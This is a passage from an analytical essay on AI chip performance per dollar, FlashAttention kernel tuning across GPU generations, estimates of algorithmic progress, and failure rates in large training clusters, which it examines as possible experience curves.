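| All twelve | 13% | 14% |
| First six | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Last six | 31% | 43% |

A steady exponential trend over time accounts for 86% of the variation in the logarithm of performance per dollar, compared with 71% for cumulative computing power and 63% for cumulative spending, the two measures of experience. The data therefore do not favour an experience curve, but they are not strong evidence for Moore's law either, because there are only twelve points and the variables all rise together.

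The most obvious fault in the fit is that it counts experience only from January 2023, leaving out all earlier AI chip production. Nvidia alone earned $11.3 billion from its computing products in the fiscal year that ended that month, according to Epoch AI. If all earlier output was equivalent to $20 billion worth of H100s, a rough and perhaps generous allowance, the learning rate rises from 13% to 21% and the experience curve fits about as well as the time trend. Sahal's argument implies that the two should fit about equally well when cumulative output grows almost exponentially.

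Data from a longer period give a similar and equally ambiguous result. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year since 2019. Comparing that growth with the 41% yearly gain in 16-bit speed per dollar gives a learning rate of about 25%, although the two trends cover different periods.

### Prices, margins and the same number on both axes

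The series is a very poor measure of learning within a generation because Epoch AI assigns nearly every chip a single price for its whole production run. The recorded value of a Blackwell GB200, for example, changes only with inflation, from 1.72 to 1.76. The H100 is an exception, with a price that falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, or about 20% after inflation. Cumulative sales of the chip rose about 76-fold from the first quarter of 2023, so the learning rate is less than 4%. That would be very low for manufacturing costs, and it probably reflects how much customers were willing to pay during the AI boom more than what the chip cost to make.

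Nearly all of the measured improvement therefore comes from buyers switching to different chips, mainly from Hopper to Blackwell. So the twelve quarters of data provide little more than one observation for testing learning across generations.

Changes in Nvidia's profit margin can also hide changes in production cost. If strong demand lets a seller raise its gross margin from 60% to 75% of the price, the price rises by 60% if the cost stays the same, and doesn't change if the cost falls by 37.5%. Performance per dollar could therefore have stayed flat until mid-2024 even if chips were becoming much cheaper to make, with Nvidia keeping the savings. For Google and Amazon, which mainly use their chips in their own data centres, Epoch AI counts what they pay their manufacturing partners. This is one reason Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Nvidia's GB300 only 2.3. If buyers switch from Nvidia to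 TPUs, the average will rise even if no chip improves.

Performance also appears on both axes when experience is measured in computing power. The computing power sold in a quarter is the money spent multiplied by performance per dollar, so a jump in performance per dollar, whatever its cause, also makes cumulative computing power grow faster. Suppose spending doubles every year and outside research raises performance per dollar by 49% a year, while producers learn nothing. Computing power then grows threefold a year, and an analyst would measure a learning rate of about 22%. Using cumulative dollars removes performance from the horizontal axis, but the analyst would still mistake the effect of outside research for learning, and would measure a learning rate of 33% in this example.

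Epoch AI's score for the newest chip, the GB300, is probably too high because it seems to be based on the chip's 4-bit speed. Halving the number of bits normally doubles the speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the closely related Blackwell Ultra B300 is about 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. If the 8-bit speed were used, the GB300's score would fall from 2.3 to about 1.5, below the GB200's, and average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025 would fall from 2.3 to about 1.9.

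### The timing of the gains

The best available test of the experience curve for AI chips is whether performance per dollar grew fastest when cumulative output did. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If cumulative output grew at the same rates, a 20% learning rate would imply that annual gains in performance per dollar fell from about 78% to 34%. Instead, annual gains rose from almost nothing to a doubling.

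Cumulative output reacts more slowly than quarterly sales, so running totals give a fairer comparison. The table compares second quarters, again with a learning rate of 20%. Its last two rows include the $20 billion allowance for output before 2023.

| | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gain in performance per dollar | 13% | 101% |
| Growth of output counted from 2023 | 8.1× | 3.9× |
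| Predicted gain | 96% | 55% |
| Growth with earlier output included | 3.4× | 3.3× |
| Predicted gain | 48% | 47% |

A different learning rate would not explain the result, because growth in cumulative output either slowed a lot or stayed about the same. The number format does not explain it either, since the second-year gain would still be about 83% if the GB300's score used its 8-bit speed.

Learning takes time to reach the market, as a defender of the experience curve could reasonably point out, but this delay also means that experience from the boom cannot account for much of Blackwell's advantage. Jouppi and colleagues put the time to design, manufacture and deploy an AI chip at two to three years. Blackwell sales began in late 2024, so if Nvidia works at a similar pace, its engineers designed most of the chip before or just after the first H100s went on sale in late 2022. They could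 learn from designing the H100 and making its predecessors, but little from the millions of H100s that customers bought in 2023 and 2024.

If the delay is that long, lessons from the boom should appear first in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026, but according to Epoch AI it had reported no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July. If Rubin improves performance per dollar more than Blackwell did, that would be consistent with delayed learning, although Nvidia's higher research spending could also explain it.

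## Software: learning to use each new chip

The performance-per-dollar figures for AI chips use peak speeds, so they leave out what programmers do with a chip once they have it. Software affects how long it takes to train a model in two ways:

training time = operations needed / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Programmers can raise utilisation, so that the same calculation finishes sooner. Researchers can also make algorithmic progress by finding methods that reach the same result with fewer operations. FlashAttention, a widely used program for one of the main calculations in language models, raises utilisation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, point out that it saves time and energy without changing the number of operations they count.

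### Why a new chip starts slowly

The calculation is attention, in which a model works out how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) relates to the others. The chip first multiplies two matrices to give each pair of tokens a score. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, a step called softmax. Finally, it multiplies these weights by a third matrix. Tensor Cores do the matrix multiplications, and a separate unit does the exponentials.

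These units improve at different rates. In one clock cycle, each processor block of an H100 can do 4,096 matrix operations and 16 exponentials. A B200 block can do 8,192 matrix operations but still 16 exponentials. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the cycles that a B200 needs for a typical piece of attention. The table adds the same calculation for the H100.

| | H100 | B200 |
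|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4,096 cycles | 2,048 cycles |
| Exponentials | 2,048 cycles | 2,048 cycles |
| Total, one after the other | 6,144 cycles | 4,096 cycles |
| Tensor Core utilisation | 67% | 50% |

A kernel that does these steps in sequence runs only 1.5 times as fast on the B200, although the Tensor Cores are twice as fast. To get the full doubling, programmers have to overlap the steps, so that the Tensor Cores work on one block of scores while the exponential unit works on another. The two units take equally long on the B200, so the overlap has to be almost perfect.

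Moving data causes a similar problem. The B200 reads its fast on-chip memory no faster per cycle than the H100. In the part of training that calculates how to adjust the model, these reads take about 30% longer than the multiplications unless programmers reorganise the work.

New number formats also create work for programmers. The H100 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) explain in *FlashAttention-3* that its 8-bit instructions accept only one of the two data layouts allowed for 16-bit instructions. The kernel has to rearrange data as it runs, and programmers also have to limit the loss of accuracy. Exponentials get no faster, so the gap in speed between them and the multiplications widens.

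Chips that share a large model also have to exchange results. Nvidia's GB200 system closely connects 72 Blackwell chips, whereas a B200 server connects eight. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that each GB200 chip produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 when every user received 60 tokens a second. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage almost disappeared, because the system was serving so few users at once that eight chips were enough. Owners benefit from the bigger system only if their software can spread a model efficiently across many chips.

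### FlashAttention from one generation to the next

Early attention kernels wrote the whole matrix of scores to the chip's main memory and then read it back. The first FlashAttention, published in 2022, avoided this by working through the matrix in small blocks that fit in fast on-chip memory. According to *FlashAttention-2* (2023), the second version was 1.7 to 3 times as fast as the first and reached 73% of the peak speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor.

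The table shows the best utilisation before and after each rewrite. The figures marked "at most" follow from how many times faster the new version was.

| Chip | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | At most 43% (first FlashAttention) | 73% (FlashAttention-2, 2023) |
| H100 | 35% (FlashAttention-2) | 75% (FlashAttention-3, 2024) |
| B200 | At most 34% (a kernel in the Triton language) or 65% (Nvidia's cuDNN library) | 71% (FlashAttention-4, 2026) |

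The H100's peak speed is about three times the A100's, but FlashAttention-2 ran only about 1.5 times as fast on the H100 as on the A100. Plain matrix multiplication reached 80–90% utilisation on the H100, so the shortfall came from the software. FlashAttention-2 ran its steps in sequence using the A100's instructions, and did not use the H100's new instructions for running multiplications and data transfers in the background.

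Each rewrite brought utilisation back to almost the same level. From the A100 to the B200, the speed of the best version rose sevenfold, from 230 to 1,613 trillion operations a second, and the chips' peak speed also rose sevenfold. Programmers kept up with the hardware but did not add to its long-run rate of improvement. They could not have added much, because a kernel that already runs at 71% of peak can become at most 1.4 times as fast.

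FlashAttention may be catching up with new chips more quickly. FlashAttention-3 appeared in July 2024, about 20 months after the first H100s went on sale. The *FlashAttention-4* blog post says its code had been public for eight months, which suggests a release around mid-2025, less than a year after Blackwell sales began. Two intervals are weak evidence, especially since the early code may have been slower than the final version. Other programmers had also written fast attention kernels for the H100 before FlashAttention-3.

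The time needed to catch up matters more when new chips arrive more often. Suppose utilisation starts at 35% on each generation and rises steadily to 75% over 20 months. With a new generation every two years, utilisation on the newest chips averages 58%. With a new generation every year, it averages 47%, because programmers have to start again before they have finished tuning for the previous chip. Average utilisation would therefore be about a fifth lower with yearly releases than with two-yearly ones, unless programmers learned to tune kernels faster.

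Attention on the B200 now has little speed left to gain, an example of Young's bounded learning over months instead of decades. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 over 24 test settings, though 1.5% slower in one group of them. Most kernels track the largest score so far to keep the exponentials from growing too large, and rescale earlier results when a larger score arrives. This kernel uses a value fixed in advance instead, which removes the rescaling, and replaces many of the exponentials with a faster approximation. In one test, the Tensor Cores were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so eliminating all the remaining idle time would raise speed by less than 4%.

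Even a revised chip within the same generation can upset the balance again. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, which makes the approximation less useful. Its peak speed for 4-bit numbers is 1.5 times that of the GB200, but in one test reported in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), it ran attention slightly more slowly, at 2,945 trillion operations a second against 2,998. The paper also describes a simpler problem, which recompiling the kernel for the B300 solves. The GB200 in the tests had 152 processor blocks and the B300 had 148. If a kernel divides its work into more simultaneous jobs than the chip has blocks, a few jobs have to wait for a second round, in which most of the chip sits idle.

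### How much faster chips get after launch

Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) write in *InferenceMAX* that hardware improves in yearly jumps, while software improves continuously. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, is a research firm that follows the chip industry. Its benchmark, now called InferenceX, repeatedly tests how fast chips run trained models with the latest software.

Nvidia's own claims are larger than most of the benchmark's results. Nvidia credits its software with making the GB200 up to five times as fast in four months on low-latency work, where each user must receive tokens quickly. Harris's post on the company's blog, *NVIDIA Blackwell Raises Bar in New InferenceMAX Benchmarks*, claims that the B200's cost per token fell fivefold in two months. For training, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records* repeats company figures of 1,088 trillion operations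 a second per chip in November 2025 and 1,648 trillion in June 2026.

| Chip and task | Period | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, running DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | Up to 2× | Patel and colleagues |
| GB200, running DeepSeek R1 | Just over 1 month | 1.2× | Patel and colleagues |
| H200, running DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | None | Patel and colleagues |
| AMD chips, running DeepSeek R1 | 2 months | Up to 2× | Patel and colleagues |
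| GB200, low-latency work | 4 months | Up to 5× | Nvidia |
| B200, cost of running gpt-oss | 2 months | 5× | Harris |
| GB300, training | 7 months | 1.5× | Digital Citizen |

Harris's figure has a low starting point. OpenAI had only just released gpt-oss, so programmers were adapting to a new model as well as a new chip. Nvidia concedes that the B200's early speeds on the model were substantially below what later software achieved. These claims are also for gains of "up to" some amount, and the gain at the best operating point can be much larger than the average. SemiAnalysis is more independent, but Nvidia engineers helped it configure the chips.

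The H200 is a late member of the Hopper generation, and Patel and colleagues attribute its flat result to excellent software from the first day, which left little to improve. But their benchmark began in October 2025, about three years after the first Hopper chips went on sale, and programmers had already had plenty of time to tune their software. Their result therefore applies to a mature chip, not a newly launched one. When running another model, Hopper still gained speed from newer software. The B200's progress also seems to have slowed, since most of its doubling came in the first two of the four months.

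These gains make chip generations harder to compare. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that in July 2026, early Rubin systems delivered five times the performance per dollar of the GB200. The gap was wider when Rubin was compared with the GB200 running its early software from 2025. For example, if software had doubled the GB200's speed since then, Rubin's advantage at a similar age would be tenfold. An experience curve fitted to measured speeds would therefore depend on the age of each chip's software at the time of testing.

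An older chip with new software can beat a newer one. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* include a test of TileRT, a program that turns an entire model into one continuously running kernel. Conventional software launches thousands of kernels one after another, and with only one user, starting and stopping them takes up much of the time. With TileRT, eight B200s gave a single user 340 tokens a second. The best conventional result was 181, on the newer GB300. The best conventional result with 8-bit numbers, which TileRT also used, was 114.

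The gain is real but narrow, because TileRT serves one user at a time. A GB300 system running conventional software produced about 50% more tokens per chip and still gave each user 154 tokens a second. Eight B200s can also read from memory fast enough to generate about 1,500 tokens a second for this model with 8-bit numbers, but TileRT's best result was 494, in a test with shorter prompts. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays in starting each memory transfer, which have not shortened across chip generations even though memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each one.

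### What carries over and what it costs

Of what programmers learn on one chip, ideas carry over best to the next. FlashAttention still processes attention in small blocks, as it did in 2022, and the fourth version kept the third's method of alternating between two blocks so that multiplications and exponentials overlap. Zadouri and colleagues also found that starting the longest jobs first works on every GPU architecture, and on an H200 this raised speed by 4–14%.

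Code carries over less well, and a kernel tuned for high utilisation on one chip may not carry over to the next at all. FlashAttention-2 runs on both the H100 and the B200, though poorly on the H100. FlashAttention-3 runs much better on the H100 because it uses instructions specific to that chip, but those instructions also prevent it from running on the B200. *MpFA* (2026) describes the same problem within Blackwell, whose consumer and data-centre chips handle data so differently that attention kernels written for one cannot fully exploit the other.

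Programmers reduce this loss by putting common parts into libraries. Together AI's *To Infinity and Beyond* (2026) describes how the cloud company's engineers got access to Rubin in September 2026 and extended their kernel library to it within days. They still had to write new matrix multiplication kernels. *FLAMIA* (2026) likewise based its 4-bit attention kernel on someone else's version of FlashAttention-4, then added its own optimisations and the kernels needed for training.

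Better tools also shorten each round of learning. Compiling a FlashAttention-3 kernel took 45–55 seconds, but a FlashAttention-4 kernel takes 1–3 seconds, so programmers can try many more variations in a day. AI systems now help with some of this tuning.

Learning spreads between organisations faster than it did among memory-chip makers. Newer versions of Nvidia's cuDNN library include many of FlashAttention-4's techniques and run about as fast. Open code makes this sharing possible, though *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that AI companies keep some of their innovations secret.

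Programmers' largest body of shared experience is with CUDA, Nvidia's platform of languages, compilers and libraries for programming its chips. Tech Edition (2025) reports Nvidia's figure of more than seven million CUDA developers. A programmer who knows CUDA can program each new generation of Nvidia chips without learning a new system, and higher-level programs usually keep running while specialists rewrite the kernels they use.

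The same experience makes it harder to change direction. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Attention relies mainly on matrix multiplication, and chip designers have concentrated on making that faster. From the H100 to the B200, peak speed for matrix multiplication rose by a factor of about 2.3, but the number of exponentials computed per second rose by only 13%. A rival type of model that relied on exponentials would have gained little from the new generation. Its inventors would also have to use hastily written kernels when comparing it with models whose kernels specialists had tuned for years.

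Buyers are in a similar position. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai both wanted to offer very fast responses. Several firms sell specialised chips for this, but according to SemiAnalysis, Xiaomi and Z.ai ran TileRT on GPUs they already had. This was probably sensible, since they can switch them to other work within hours, but it also gives programmers another reason to write for GPUs. Jovanovic and Nyarko's model predicts this behaviour, since the most skilled users of a technology lose the most by leaving it.

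AMD's experience shows the disadvantage of starting with less developed software. Its chips ran some models about as cheaply as Nvidia's B200 when programmers used only some of the main optimisations. But they fell well behind when programmers combined three optimisations that leading AI companies use together, and Patel and colleagues blame AMD's software. That software also improved quickly, so a rival can close part of the gap.

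Lock-in may make carry-over look more valuable than it is. We can observe how much faster programmers work when they stay with Nvidia, but not how fast AI would have improved if they had spent the same effort on a different kind of chip.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual. They estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from using more computation and attribute the rest to better algorithms, so any error in estimating the effect of computation also causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

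The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which compared hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, that interval corresponds to a reduction of anywhere from about 380-fold (halving every 14 months) to about 17-million-fold (halving every 5 months). The paper's central estimate for 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold.

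Later work suggests that this estimate is too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 argument by Whitfill that newer models tend to be both larger and more efficient, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimate about tenfold.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the older version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the change from older networks to transformers, the design behind current language models, saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, which exaggerates their combined effect. Including other studies' estimates for better data and a few other changes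 brought the total to about 76, less than 1% of the 22,000-fold gain.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

They concluded that most of the missing gain appears only when developers use a lot of computation. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

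They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduces it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a reduction of about 3,360 times. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

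| Estimate for 2012–2023 | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors | 22,000× | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 1.3 × 10²² operations | 3,360× | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 10¹⁶ operations | About 20× | 1.3× |

The 3,360-fold estimate is equivalent to halving every 11 months, which is within Ho and co-authors' interval. More surprisingly, the last row shows that for someone with a small budget, algorithms improved more slowly than hardware did.

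A simple model shows why the gain depends on scale. Suppose a model's error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls with computation C as C^(−α), and that α (alpha) is larger for the new algorithm than for the old one. If the old algorithm needs computation C to reach some level of error, the new one needs only C/f(C), where

f(C) = k · C^γ, with γ = 1 − α_old/α_new

and k is a constant. The efficiency gain f grows as budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything more. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern transformers would appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, simply because training budgets grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. That implies a γ of about 0.35. Relative to an ordinary transformer, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their rate of progress is zero.

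This makes it hard to count hardware learning and software learning separately. Suppose chipmakers raise performance per dollar tenfold and laboratories spend the same amount as before. The laboratories can then train with ten times as much computation, and the transformer's measured advantage over an LSTM grows by a factor of 10^0.35, or 2.2. The usual method attributes this gain to better algorithms, although it came entirely from better chips.

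It can also produce an apparent experience curve without any learning. If an analyst counts all the computation ever used for training as experience, and this total grows by the same factor of 4.1 a year, a γ of 0.35 looks like a learning rate of about 21%. That rate would reflect a property of transformers rather than what researchers learned by training them.

Other researchers treat this effect in different ways. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training computation. For its main estimates, it assumes that better algorithms raise the whole line by the same amount, but it acknowledges that they might make the line steeper instead, which would benefit the largest training runs most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough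 computation to use them. In that case, a sudden leap in algorithms would achieve little until laboratories had more chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence for scale dependence conclusive, which is too strong. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. By a common rule of thumb, training a model of that size takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so their main result extrapolates about 100,000-fold. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent much less effort finding the best settings for large LSTMs, which may make LSTMs look worse than they are. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the difference in exponents is 25% larger or smaller, but the total gain is sensitive to that difference.

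Their estimates also stop in 2023, before AI progress sped up. They did no experiments on training data, though Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that data is the main source of recent progress in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Their estimates also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that switching to these models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, although the models cost considerably more to run.

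## Infrastructure: learning to build and run large clusters

Kernels determine how fast a single chip works, but a large training run needs tens of thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months. Engineers have to connect, power and cool the chips, and keep the run going when parts fail. They have also done this across several hardware generations, so infrastructure may have its own experience curve.

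### What has to work besides the chips

In each step of training, every GPU processes its share of the data, and the GPUs then exchange results so that all copies of the model change in the same way. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on average. In conventional training, one slow GPU delays all the others, and a failed one stops the run.

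The network has to carry these exchanges quickly. Meta's clusters of more than 100,000 GPUs span several buildings, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within a rack. Engineers therefore limit the distance between the GPUs that communicate most.

Power is difficult to manage because demand can change suddenly. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how tens of thousands of GPUs reduce their power consumption at once when they are all waiting for the same message. Cooling affects speed as well as safety, since a GPU slows down when it gets too hot.

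Storage holds checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from which a run can resume. If the system saves one every 30 minutes, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average. Scheduling software then has to find the faulty machine among thousands, replace it and restart the job.

### Why failures grow with the size of the cluster

If each GPU causes a failure once every M hours on average, a cluster of N GPUs fails once every M/N hours on average. If M is 50,000 hours (almost six years), a server with eight GPUs fails once or twice a year, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails twice an hour.

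Llama 3's training run came very close to this rate. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or one for every 51,000 GPU-hours. The same arithmetic applies to network parts. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link in a 100,000-GPU cluster lasts five years on average, the first failure will still come within half an hour.

Each failure also stops the run for some time r, including the time needed to repeat lost work. As long as the losses are small, the share of time lost is

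lost share = N · r / M

Operators can learn to prevent failures, which raises M, and to recover faster, which lowers r. But the cluster size, N, keeps growing. Suppose r/M follows an experience curve with exponent b, and cumulative experience grows in proportion to N. The lost share is then proportional to N^(1−b). With b = 0.32, it rises by 60% each time the cluster doubles in size. Operators would need a learning rate of 50% to keep it constant.

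### Operating experience

The table compares how often jobs stopped. The figures for Meta's two smaller jobs come from *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) and *TrainMover* (2024). The Microsoft figures come from *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper about training on newly introduced chips. The figures for Meta's 32,000-GPU job assume eight GPUs per server.

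| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, OPT-175B | 992 | 8.4 hours | 8,000 |
| Meta, smaller job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,000 |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, later job | 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Microsoft, new chips | 1,600 | 4.3 hours | 7,000 |

Meta's clusters grew 32-fold from OPT-175B to the 32,000-GPU job, but interruptions became only about three times as frequent, because each chip caused a tenth as many in the same amount of time. Better chips explain part of that drop. *TrainMover* cites an estimate that H100s run twice as long between failures as their predecessors, the A100s.

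Meta's engineers also learned to deal with particular faults. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), GPU failures caused 30% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3. In the later job, faulty GPU computation caused only 7%, which Salpekar and colleagues attribute to earlier work on specific faults and to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. If the two categories are comparable, these failures fell by about 85% per server. New problems offset some of this gain. Attached devices such as solid-state drives, which had caused almost no interruptions before, caused 18% in the later job, partly because of a firmware bug.

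Effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress, also improved. It was above 90% for Llama 3 and 95–97% for the 32,000-GPU job, which ran on a cluster twice the size. Little remains to be gained at that scale. Going from 90% to 97% gives 8% more training in the same time, but going from 97% to 100% would add only another 3%.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published similar results. Its *MegaScale* (2024) system obtained 55.2% utilisation on 12,288 GPUs, 1.34 times as much as Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that reached up to 97% effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Without such a system, a stalled job can go unnoticed for about 30 minutes, until a timer runs out. ByteDance's system checks the network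 every 30 seconds, keeps spare machines ready and removes a whole group of suspect machines without first identifying the faulty one.

ByteDance's engineers also improved their code while the runs were in progress. Utilisation rose by a factor of 1.25 for a conventional model and 1.58 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Wan and colleagues explain that other programmers had already optimised the training of conventional models, so the first version of their code for these models had less room to improve. Shared experience gave the conventional run a better start, much as carry-over does when a chip enters production.

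Utilisation on a given chip can keep rising for years. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model at 41% utilisation. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54% for the same model on up to 2,304 H100s with later software, although these clusters were much smaller than Meta's.

Conventional methods work poorly at about 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size fails every 18 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Setting up connections, one part of the restart, took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

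Their solution divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group restarts while the others keep training. This reduces the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%. They measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs, but checked the effect on model quality with only 256.

The comparison depends heavily on the failure rate. If GPUs failed only as often as in the 32,000-GPU job, a cluster of 100,000 would fail every 50 minutes. Ten-minute restarts would then leave 80% effective training time even without the new method. Larger clusters may have more failures per GPU, but if so, some of what operators learned on smaller ones did not carry over.

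Software now handles most failures without human help. In one large training job described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), software resolved 89 of 99 failures. Silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, is harder to handle automatically. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this kind to seven machines, and some investigations took several days.

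### From eight-chip servers to racks of 72

New hardware can undo much of this progress. The new chips in Microsoft's cluster caused interruptions about seven times as often as Llama 3's H100s did, and many of the faults had no error code. Within months, the team raised the cluster's effective utilisation 7.9-fold to 94% and cut average recovery time from 2.5 hours to less than 10 minutes. It built its system on cluster software that Microsoft had released in 2018, so the engineers could reuse general knowledge of how to run a cluster, but they had to learn the new chips' faults from scratch.

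Nvidia's move from servers with eight GPUs to racks with 72 is a larger test. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes a GB300 rack as having 18 trays of four GPUs and 18 switch chips, with a link from every GPU to every switch chip. That makes 1,296 links, and one faulty switch chip affects all 72 GPUs. The racks also need liquid cooling. Each GPU in the earlier GB200 version uses 1,200 watts, compared with 700 for an H100.

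Operators could keep using checkpoints, spare machines and automatic restarts, which do not depend on the type of server. Their main difficulty was the copper backplane, the wiring that connects the GPUs within a rack. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that it was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing its faults were inadequate. Blackwell sales had begun in late 2024, but nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on GB200 racks.

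Patel and Nishball thought the GB200 was taking only slightly longer than earlier generations to become useful. In their tests on 128 H100s, utilisation rose from 34% to 54% during 2024, the second year after customers began installing that chip in large numbers.

Downtime matters more when the hardware is expensive. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs about 1.6 times as much per GPU as an H100, including running costs, so it has to be at least 1.6 times as fast to be worth buying. If its racks were out of service 10% more of the time, it would have to be almost 1.8 times as fast.

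The next generation, Rubin, uses the same basic rack as Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues expected in July 2026 that Nvidia would increase production of Rubin racks much faster, because it had experience with Blackwell's backplane and because Rubin's trays are simpler and have no internal cables. Rubin can also run Blackwell's kernels, whereas Blackwell could not run Hopper's. An early test by CoreWeave, a cloud company, suggested that the backplane worked well, but the test used a single pre-production rack.

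If the forecast is right, little of the relevant experience carried over from Hopper servers to Blackwell racks, but much more carried over from Blackwell to Rubin. That would fit Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, in which people lose more of their skill when they make a bigger jump in technology. Some of the improvement would also come from design. If Nvidia's engineers removed the cables because they had caused trouble in Blackwell, what they learned from Blackwell lowers the constant a for every Rubin rack, including the first.

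### Building data centres

Data centres have grown quickly, but it is less clear that builders have become better at building them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and co-authors, estimates that the computing speed of the leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year, their hardware cost 1.9-fold and their power needs twofold. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, the growth in speed came equally from more chips and faster chips, at 1.6-fold a year each. Performance per watt rose 34% a year, almost entirely because of more efficient chips rather than better cooling and power systems.

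The largest sites have grown even faster since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Its *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI puts the time needed to build a gigawatt site at 2.1 years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. If build times stayed the same while the capacity of the largest site grew 2.3-fold a year, builders would be installing more megawatts per month each year. Experience could explain that, but so could larger budgets, which let developers hire more crews and put up several buildings at once.

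The fastest projects take much less time. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, had no computing power in February 2025 and the equivalent of 280,000 H100s less than eight months later, according to Epoch AI. Meta began clearing land for another site in April 2025 and had the first structures up in eight weeks. It then installed GPUs in large tents before the concrete walls of the permanent buildings had cured.

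SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) offers the most direct evidence that construction has sped up. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, followed 138 American projects due to open in 2025. It found that the median project opened five months earlier than expected from older planning models, and that large sites took no longer than small ones. SynMax attributes this to standard modular designs, closer control of suppliers and temporary structures such as Meta's tents.

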